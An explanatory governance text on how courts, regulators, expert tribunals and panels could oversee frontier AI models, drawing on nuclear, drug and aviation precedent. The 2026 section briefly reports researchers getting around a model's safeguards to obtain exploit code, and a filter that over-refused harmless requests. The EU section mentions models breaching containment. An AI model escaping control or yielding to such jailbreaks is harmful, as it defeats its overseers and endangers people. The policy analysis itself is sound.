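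Some evidence is too dangerous to discuss in open court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) observes that US officials often discipline leakers internally because a trial could disclose more secrets. Britain allows closed hearings in some security cases, where a vetted "special advocate" represents the excluded party but generally can't discuss the secret evidence with them. Such hearings would disadvantage campaign groups more than developers, who know what their own models can do.

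Judges can appoint their own technical experts, but few have. In a survey from the late 1980s, only about a fifth of US federal trial judges said they had ever appointed one. In 1996 a judge handling claims about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not link the implants to the diseases at issue. Their report was useful, but two years would be too long to wait in a dispute about one AI model. Courts have also used simpler methods, such as having both sides prepare a joint technical appendix or asking for explanatory briefs after the hearing.

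### How a court changes the error rate

Even a court that is only as accurate as the regulator can make the system safer or more dangerous, depending on who can appeal. Suppose, using the invented error rates from the earlier example of a court's veto over laws, that a regulator and a court that decides afresh each block 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

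If only members of the public can appeal, the court again acts as an extra veto. The share of unsafe models released falls to 20% × 20% = 4%, but the share of safe models blocked rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%.

If only developers can appeal, the court reviews only the models that the regulator blocked, so a block stands only if both bodies agree. If each body independently blocks 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, they agree on 80% × 80% = 64% of unsafe models, and the other 36% get through. Wrongful blocks fall to 10% × 10% = 1% of safe models.

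A judge and a regulator who read the same flawed test report will make some of the same mistakes. The last two columns show the results if the court repeats 60% of the regulator's mistakes but its overall accuracy stays the same.

| Who can appeal | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked | Unsafe released, shared mistakes | Safe blocked, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
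| The public only | 4% | 19% | 12% | 14% |
| Developers only | 36% | 1% | 28% | 6% |
| Both | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Adding a court does less good and less harm when the court tends to make the same mistakes as the regulator. If it repeated every mistake, the appeal would change nothing. In the last row, every loser is assumed to appeal, so the court replaces the regulator and accuracy improves only if the court makes fewer mistakes.

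Deference also weakens these effects. If only developers could appeal and a deferential court reversed 5% of the blocks on unsafe models, the share of unsafe models released would rise from 20% to 24%, rather than to 36%. But one-sided appeals can influence a regulator before anyone sues, because an official who knows that only developers can take her to court has a reason to approve doubtful models.

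### Who can sue

US federal courts come close to letting only developers challenge a regulator's decision. A claimant needs "standing", which means showing a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a ruling could remedy. A developer can easily show this when the regulator blocks its model, but people who fear harm from an approved model usually can't.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors could not challenge the drug regulator's decision to relax its rules on an abortion pill, because they did not prescribe the pill and could not show that the change would injure them. The Court added that the doctors could not sue even if no one else could.

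Courts have sometimes accepted a small increase in risk as an injury. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington heard an environmental group's challenge to exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Expert evidence suggested that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would develop skin cancer as a result.

The same reasoning might not help with AI. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of killing a million of the 340 million people in the United States. Each person's added risk is about 1 in 340,000, so a group of 500,000 would lose about 1.5 members on average, close to the figure in the pesticide case. But there is a 99.9% chance that the model would kill none of them. A judge who asked whether any member was likely to be injured would probably say no.

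Congress can't simply waive the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a statute letting any citizen sue did not remove that requirement. State governments have a better chance of meeting it. In 2007 the court let Massachusetts sue over climate change because the state was losing coastline to the sea. State courts can also set looser standing rules. A federal AI law could let the public challenge approvals before a body inside the regulator, where the constitutional standing requirement does not apply.

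A regulator that does nothing is even harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The law professor Cass Sunstein, in a panel discussion with Pierce, Elliott and colleagues, said the ruling pointed "in the wrong direction" by distinguishing so sharply between action and inaction. The distinction is especially awkward for AI safety because failing to examine a dangerous model can do as much damage as approving it.

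### Constitutional claims by developers

A legislature that wanted its regulator to have the final say might try to bar all appeals. In the United States it could probably bar some, but constitutional claims are much harder to exclude. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a statute prevented a former CIA employee from challenging his dismissal on ordinary administrative-law grounds, but not on constitutional ones.

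Developers could claim that a regulator had taken their property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argues that the government must define when developers gain a legal interest in their models. If a company has always needed a licence to release a model, it has little to lose until it gets one, but it has a much stronger claim to a hearing if the regulator later revokes that licence. Mark and Scher consider due process a negligible obstacle to a licensing scheme, though they still advise regulators to settle in advance when the legal interest begins.

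Free speech claims are more likely to cause trouble. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, because weights instruct a machine and don't communicate ideas between people. They expect courts to allow a licensing scheme for releases even if it covers some speech. Classifying AI research as secret would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

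A free speech claim could also help a developer avoid judicial deference to the regulator. Appeals courts often re-examine the facts in such cases, so a company that would lose an argument about test results might present it as one about expression. And if a licensing scheme does restrict speech, the legislature can't bar courts from reviewing licensing decisions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required quick decisions by the censor and a prompt ruling from a judge.

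The right to a jury limits how regulators can impose penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission used an in-house judge to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that defendants are entitled to a jury trial in federal court when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. The majority emphasised that the charge resembled fraud claims that juries had long decided. It distinguished a 1977 ruling that let a workplace safety agency impose fines without a jury for breaches of new technical standards.

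A federal AI regulator could therefore face different rules for different penalties. It would probably need a jury to fine a developer for lying in a safety case. A fine for missing a required test looks more like the workplace cases, although a developer would certainly dispute that. *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties, so it does not give a company the right to a jury when a regulator refuses to approve its model. The federal jury right also doesn't bind state courts, where the attorneys general of California and New York would sue under their AI laws.

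## Regulators with power to approve or block a model

No company may start a nuclear reactor or sell a new drug until a regulator agrees that doing so is safe. US law gives no official that power over AI models. But in the summer of 2026, the federal government forced one company to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to hold back its own.

### How Britain licenses a reactor

A company with a new reactor design usually takes it to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) years before building anything. ONR's specialists read the safety case and send written questions. If the answers don't satisfy them, they can raise a "regulatory issue", which the company has to resolve before ONR will accept the design. The French-designed EPR went through this process between 2007 and 2012. In 2009 inspectors objected that the computers running the reactor were too closely connected to those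 meant to shut it down in an emergency, and the designers eventually added a backup that used no computers.

After ONR accepts a design, the operator still needs a site licence before it can build. ONR can also set "hold points", such as loading the first fuel, which the operator may not pass without consent. Once the reactor is running, inspectors keep visiting, the operator must review its whole safety case at least every ten years, and ONR can order a shutdown.

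The Hunterston B power station in Scotland had a safety case that allowed about 350 cracks in a reactor's graphite core. In 2018 its operator, EDF, shut down one reactor for inspection and found more cracks than that. EDF argued in a new safety case that the reactor could still shut down safely in an earthquake. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepted the new case in August 2020, after the reactor had stood idle for nearly two and a half years, but allowed the reactor to run for only about six months.

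### How the US approves a drug

A drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least twice. Before testing a drug on people, it submits its laboratory and animal results and waits 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. After the trials, it applies to sell the drug. FDA reviewers receive data on individual patients, so they can rerun the company's analysis instead of trusting its summary. They ask questions, inspect factories and trial sites, and aim to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application for review. They then approve the drug or send a letter listing what is missing.

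The FDA's position used to be weaker. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. In September 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She had no proof that it was dangerous, but she kept finding the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. Later in 1962 Congress required companies to show that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

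An AI regulator that had to prove a model dangerous would be in the position Frances Kelsey was in when she reviewed thalidomide at the FDA, but without her option of delaying approval by declaring the application incomplete. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, the regulator can refuse approval because the evidence is thin.

Approval can be hard to withdraw. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011 on limited evidence. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw approval, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

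### What it takes to refuse

A regulator also needs people who can find flaws in a safety case. ONR has roughly 700 staff and the FDA's drug centre has several thousand. The companies they regulate cover much of the cost. ONR recovers nearly all its costs from industry, and the FDA charges more than $4 million for an application that includes clinical data. Fees let a regulator hire as its workload grows without asking the legislature for money each time.

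Both bodies can insist on seeing data because they can withhold approval until the company provides it, a power that the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did not have.

But an AI regulator with the same staff, money and powers as the FDA would still lack an equivalent of the drug trial, because nobody has one that shows whether a model will help someone cause an epidemic. A drug trial counts how many patients got better and how many were harmed, and scientists broadly agree on how to interpret the results.

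### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also delegate much of its work to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA at first kept responsibility for most of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

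The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Boeing made the software about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA certification staff didn't learn of the change. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found that at least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this and didn't tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

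A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Delegation explains why the FAA understood MCAS so poorly before the first crash, but not the decision to keep the fleet flying, which FAA officials made themselves when they already had the estimate.

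The FAA defended delegation by saying it had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that doing everything in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it, and made it illegal for their managers to pressure them.

### When officials should do the testing themselves

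*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Oxford University, compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. They included aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. The study scored each regime on how severe and uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where these scores were high and a few large firms dominated the industry.

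They turned this pattern into a procedure for deciding who should do an audit. A government should first ask whether the audit is critical, meaning that a mistake could have severe consequences or that the tests are still unsettled. If so, it should use its own staff or auditors it appoints, because an auditor chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient so that it gets hired again. The government should then ask who has the skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Private auditors make more sense if there are many routine audits to do and they don't involve dangerous secrets.

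For frontier AI, this would mean that officials test models for the most severe risks, with access to the models' internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could check a company's management, most of its security and its results on standard benchmarks. Stein and colleagues estimated that investigating a single threat might take up to a dozen people, and that a regulator in the US or EU might need hundreds. At the FDA, technical specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams.

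The study describes how regimes divide the work but does not measure how well they perform. It assumes that a regime suited to its industry will be effective. It also places aviation among the industries with heavy public involvement, although Boeing's employees approved most of the MAX's certification plans. Officials may therefore do less than the formal arrangement suggests.

Still, one of its observations fits the FAA's history well. In several industries, officials first did the audits themselves, then wrote standards based on what they had learned, and only then handed work to private auditors. US policy on AI is reversing this order, with companies hiring auditors before anyone has settled what a good audit is.

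### Capture by industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. It can happen without bribes, for example when officials depend on a company's data, share its assumptions or hope to work there.

Some of the better evidence on whether officials favor future employers comes from patents, where researchers can compare many similar decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. An official who checks frontier models would have few possible employers outside government, mostly the companies whose models she checks.

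Capture also contributed to the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tepco, and called the disaster man-made. Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012. In November 2024 the new regulator refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because the operator of the Tsuruga plant could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

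The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to design a regulator carefully, but a weak reason not to have one, because a company that judges its own safety case already controls the decision. Industry fees also need scrutiny, since they can give companies influence over the regulator. Congress has to renew the FDA's user fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its review targets with the industry before each renewal.

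### Over-caution

The opposite complaint is that regulators refuse too much, because people blame them more for approving harmful drugs than for delaying useful ones. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the rate of new drugs reaching the US market had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, without any clear improvement in how well new drugs worked. The number of new drugs reaching the British market also fell, so the law probably did not cause the whole drop.

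Later evidence is more mixed. From 1992 the FDA used fees from drug companies to hire reviewers and speed up its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs the companies later withdrew as unsafe had taken at most 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers seems to have been a better way to speed up decisions than rushing existing reviewers.

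These results support approving medicines faster, but they apply poorly to AI. An unsafe drug harms some of the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. The estimate of 56,000 lost years would matter little if one approval in a thousand could kill millions of people who had never taken the drug. Most models carry no such risk, so the harm from delay matters much more for them, and a regulator should be able to clear them quickly.

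### Washington's informal approvals in 2026

Some US officials likened the AI oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reported, but the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 was looser. Under the order, developers may offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency administers the scheme's classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

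Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, a week later. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to foreigners working at Anthropic (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

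Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, in one case with code to exploit them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that older and weaker models could do the same. It still trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also refused more harmless requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in his letter, cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models, and warned that he could reimpose the restrictions. Most of the public technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and the government has published no account to compare it with.

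With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, two White House offices instead asked the company to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI first released the model on 26 June to about 20 customers, each of whom the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had called the chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

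On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

### Licensing without published rules

The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government, without authority from Congress, now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had declined to publish its framework for vetting models. The Center warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's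 model to help a competitor. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been justified.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI because it expects capture and political favouritism, but it considers the present system worse in some ways. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and allow an appeal, while outsiders don't know what made Fable too dangerous to release or what made it safe again. Anthropic also wants safeguards, and supports a power to block unsafe models if a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

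The order would have been difficult to appeal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. That Act exempts such decisions from ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, although constitutional claims remain possible. Lutnick therefore had nearly final authority over whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate for 18 days in June.

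The government's case is that it faced an urgent security risk and imposed no general licensing. Officials feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies might misuse the models, and the CIA's director compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). Fable returned within three weeks, far faster than the FDA reviews a drug. The clause about licensing limited only what the executive order itself authorised, so the Commerce Department kept its existing powers over exports.

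But the government could have acted on 12 June and still published its reasons a week later, without the details of the technique. Other developers would then at least have known what to avoid.

In a further round of commitments in December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January, they are to have minimum internal standards for safety controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. Each company hires its own auditor, which Stein and colleagues considered suitable only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

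### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Union's AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

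Developers don't need permission before releasing a model. Those that signed the EU's code of practice promise to send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, which is close to a safety case. But they don't need the office to accept the report before they put the model on sale.

If the office has doubts, it can proceed in steps:

1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
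2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code. A warning from the EU's scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation.
3. It can discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments.
4. It can require the developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns, to reduce the risk.
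5. The Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate".

The Act calls the last two steps "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. A recall is of little use once the developer has published the weights.

| | Permission before release or start-up | Published standard | Power to act afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
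| ONR | Yes, at each hold point | Yes | Can order a shutdown |
| FDA | Yes | Yes | Can withdraw approval, sometimes after years |
| US practice on AI in 2026 | Not by law, but sometimes in effect | No | Export controls |
| EU AI Office | No | Yes, in general terms | Can restrict, withdraw or recall |

The EU system is easier to defend than the American one because a company can find out what the law requires. However, it leaves the first decision to the developer, and the AI Office has to notice a problem before it can act. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, who also worked on research and industrial policy. Stein and colleagues' estimate suggests that this is too few for the office to test models itself.

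### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Many Americans who want an AI regulator would like it to be independent of the president. From 1935, Congress could arrange this by creating a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court ended that option on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ruling six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

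The majority reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone exercising it. An agency exercises that power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases or sues in the government's name. A body that licensed AI models would do at least one of these. On the same day, the court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", but a new AI agency would have no such tradition. The dissenting justices reasonably asked why only monetary policy should get this treatment.

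Even before the ruling, President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. The Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre is also under pressure. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The three federal AI bills would put their regulator in the same department, whose secretary the president could always dismiss.

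A regulator can be independent even if the president can dismiss its head. The president has always been able to dismiss the head of the FDA, yet the agency's scientists usually decide which drugs to approve. In 2011, however, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA when it wanted to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed her decision in 2013, finding it politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. She lost because the judge could compare her reasons with a statute and a scientific record. Lutnick's decision on Fable left no such public record.

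Congress can still slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. In a five-member AI commission split three to two, requiring four votes would stop the president's appointees from deciding alone. Two members could then block a model if it needs approval, or let a dangerous one through if models go ahead unless the commission objects. The president could also dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty, so the law would need to require four votes however many seats are filled.

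People who think only elected officials should accept risks for the public may welcome *Slaughter*, since voters can hold a president responsible for what the regulator approves. Requiring the president to take public responsibility for the decision would strengthen this argument, which is weak if the White House can clear a model and then deny having done so.

States have more freedom, because the ruling concerns only the federal executive. California's constitution gives members of its utilities regulator six-year terms and lets only the legislature remove them, by a two-thirds vote in each house and for specific faults such as corruption. The state could give an AI regulator the same protection, unless Congress passed a law displacing state regulation of AI models.

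## Expert panels and tribunals

People who want independent experts to judge AI models often don't say whether the experts would advise or decide. An expert panel gives advice or findings, which a regulator or court may disregard. An expert tribunal hears both sides and issues a ruling that binds them unless a higher body reverses it. Both panels and tribunals exist in other fields, and the European Union already has a panel for AI.

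### Tribunals with technical members

If someone objects to a nuclear licence in the United States, a three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board can hear the dispute. The federal rule in eCFR's *§ 2.321 Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards* requires one member to be qualified to run administrative proceedings and the other two to have technical or other expertise suited to the issues. A lawyer usually chairs. A geologist on the board can question a witness about a fault line without waiting for the parties' lawyers to ask.

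*The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel* (2013), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the licensing boards' parent panel the agency's "independent trial-level adjudicatory body." But board members are NRC employees and the commissioners can review their decisions, so the commissioners have final authority within the agency.

The boards rarely refuse a licence outright. One did in January 1984, because it had no confidence in contractors' quality checks at the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois. An appeal board sent the case back, and the licensing board approved the plant that October after hearing evidence from a programme of reinspections. In 2013 another board held that restarting a damaged reactor at San Onofre in California amounted to changing its licence, which entitled opponents to a hearing. The owner closed the plant less than a month later.

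The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal can replace a regulator's decision with its own. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority fined the drug companies Pfizer and Flynn about £90 million for overcharging the health service for an epilepsy medicine. The tribunal overturned the main finding in 2018. The authority issued a new decision in 2022, and in 2024 the tribunal found errors in that one too. An ordinary court would probably have sent the case back again, but the tribunal itself ruled that the companies had broken the law and fined them almost £70 million. This came eight years after the original fine.

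In merger cases, the same tribunal can review an official's decision only on the grounds an ordinary court could use. Its economists know just as much about mergers, but the statute doesn't let them replace the official's judgment with their own. A law that created an AI tribunal would therefore have to specify its standard of review as well as its members' qualifications.

In Sweden's land and environment courts, technical judges sit alongside legal judges. In January 2018, one of these courts advised the government not to approve a permanent store for spent nuclear fuel unless the company behind it produced better evidence that its copper canisters would resist corrosion. The radiation safety regulator had recommended approval. The government approved the store in 2022, after the company had submitted more research, and the court issued a permit with conditions in 2024.

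Two expert bodies had disagreed about the same canisters, so someone still had to decide between them. The Swedish procedure handled this well because the court stated its doubts in public and elected ministers took responsibility for going ahead.

In New South Wales, the Land and Environment Court can decide afresh whether a development should proceed. Its commissioners include planners, engineers and ecologists. In 2019 the chief judge refused permission for a coal mine at Rocky Hill because it would harm the landscape and the local community and add to greenhouse gas emissions. He could not weigh a view against jobs by measurement alone, so he had to make a value judgement that many people would expect from a politician.

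| Tribunal | Who sits | Who appoints them | Who can reverse a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Safety and Licensing Board | Usually a lawyer and two technical members | The NRC | The NRC, then a federal appeals court |
| UK Competition Appeal Tribunal | A legal chair and two others, often economists | Ministers, with an independent commission recommending the chairs | The Court of Appeal, on points of law and the size of fines |
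| Swedish land and environment court | Usually a legal judge, a technical judge and two specialist members | The government appoints the judges | A specialist appeal court, if it agrees to hear the case |
| New South Wales Land and Environment Court | A judge or expert commissioners | The state governor, on ministers' advice | A judge or the Court of Appeal, on points of law |

The British and Australian tribunals usually have the final say on technical questions, because the courts above them mostly hear points of law. Sweden's appeal court has its own technical judges and can re-examine the evidence. For AI, the Swedish approach would guard better against one tribunal's mistake but need twice as many specialists.

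### The EU's scientific panel

The EU AI Act's scientific panel has 60 members and cannot make binding decisions. The European Commission recruited them for renewable two-year terms, with no more than three from any country, and most work in universities. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

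The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* allows this if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the Act's systemic-risk category. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can lead the Commission to put a model in that category, which brings extra duties for the developer.

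An alert needs the votes of a majority of all members, which is 31 if every seat is filled. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or take other measures. If it decides to take none of these steps, it closes the alert. The alert itself imposes nothing on the developer, but a developer that objected to a measure could challenge the Commission in the EU courts.

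Several rules make the panel weaker than its membership suggests. It cannot demand documents from a developer. A member leading one of its tasks can ask the AI Office to obtain them if a third of the panel agrees, but the office may refuse. The regulation requires the office to give reasons for such a refusal but doesn't mention reasons for closing an alert. The regulation also provides pay only for tasks the office has requested, so members who spent weeks documenting a danger the office had missed would apparently be unpaid for that work.

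The panel's record is short. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to answer questions about every time a model breached containment. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to late November mentions no alert.

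Requiring the AI Office to answer each of the panel's alerts publicly, with dangerous details removed, would be an easy improvement. The office could still disagree with the panel, but it would have to explain why.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

An advisory panel may decide most cases in practice if the regulator nearly always agrees with it. The FDA provides the best evidence on this, because its committees of outside doctors and scientists vote in public on whether to approve particular drugs.

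*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) compared committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's actions over the following year. The FDA went against the advice about 22% of the time. When they disagreed, the agency tended to be less willing than its advisers to approve new products, but less willing too to act on the safety of products already on sale. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the FDA departed from the committee's advice after 13 of 27 meetings on safety, and in 12 of those 13 cases it did less than the committee wanted.

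An AI panel might meet the same reluctance from regulators. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use would be far more disruptive than delaying an unreleased one, so a regulator would find it easier to accept advice against a release than advice to recall a model.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's later decision matched the committee's vote in 88% of the 298 cases where the two could be compared. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees had supported and, eventually, a third of those they had opposed. Half of the approvals that followed a negative vote came more than 700 days later, by which time new evidence may have emerged, but the FDA rarely asked the committee to look again.

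These figures measure agreement, not influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may persuade the agency or predict what it would have done anyway. The agency might also organise meetings to favour the result it wants.

The FDA usually chooses whether to consult an advisory committee. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that the share of new drugs that a committee reviewed before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. That year the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. The EU panel has the advantage that it can issue an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask. A law that relied on an advisory panel for AI should specify when the regulator must consult it.

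### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the journal *Science* something between a panel and a tribunal, which would hold a trial about scientific facts but leave the policy decision to others. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, recounts that Kantrowitz distrusted advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and lacked public accountability. Kantrowitz wanted to separate scientific questions from political ones and judges from advocates, and to publish the results.

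The idea attracted little attention until the mid-1970s, when journalists began to call it the "science court". In 1976 a White House task force that Kantrowitz chaired set out a procedure:

1. The court invites interested groups to apply and chooses an advocate for each side.
2. Each advocate submits statements of scientific fact, and the judges remove any that express values.
3. The other side accepts or challenges each statement, and the advocates cross-examine each other in public.
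4. The judges, who are scientists from neighbouring fields, rule on the statements still in dispute.
5. The court publishes the facts both sides accept, its findings on the others, and the questions that nobody yet knows enough to answer.

Kantrowitz (1977) stressed in *Science Court Experiment* that a science court would make no policy recommendations. He proposed judges from neighbouring fields because they could follow the evidence but were less likely to have taken sides.

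More than 250 people attended a public meeting on the plan in September 1976, and both presidential candidates endorsed the principle that year. The following year, the governor of Minnesota suggested a science court to settle a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line, but a mediator failed to get the utilities and their opponents to agree on a procedure. Meanwhile, the new Carter administration let the national experiment drop. Kantrowitz concluded that neither politicians nor scientists wanted "an institution that might not be easy to control".

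He did claim some successes. He said the threat of a science court had brought doctors together to debate routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice. He also said a federal energy agency had used the method to compare fusion reactor designs. But nobody ever tested the full procedure on a major public controversy, so its record doesn't show whether it works.

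Some critics thought cross-examination would reward skilful debaters, and others feared that the court's findings would acquire an official status that discouraged dissent. The most serious objection was that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated. The critic Barry Casper pointed out that someone has to choose which factual questions the court will consider, and that this choice depends on what that person cares about.

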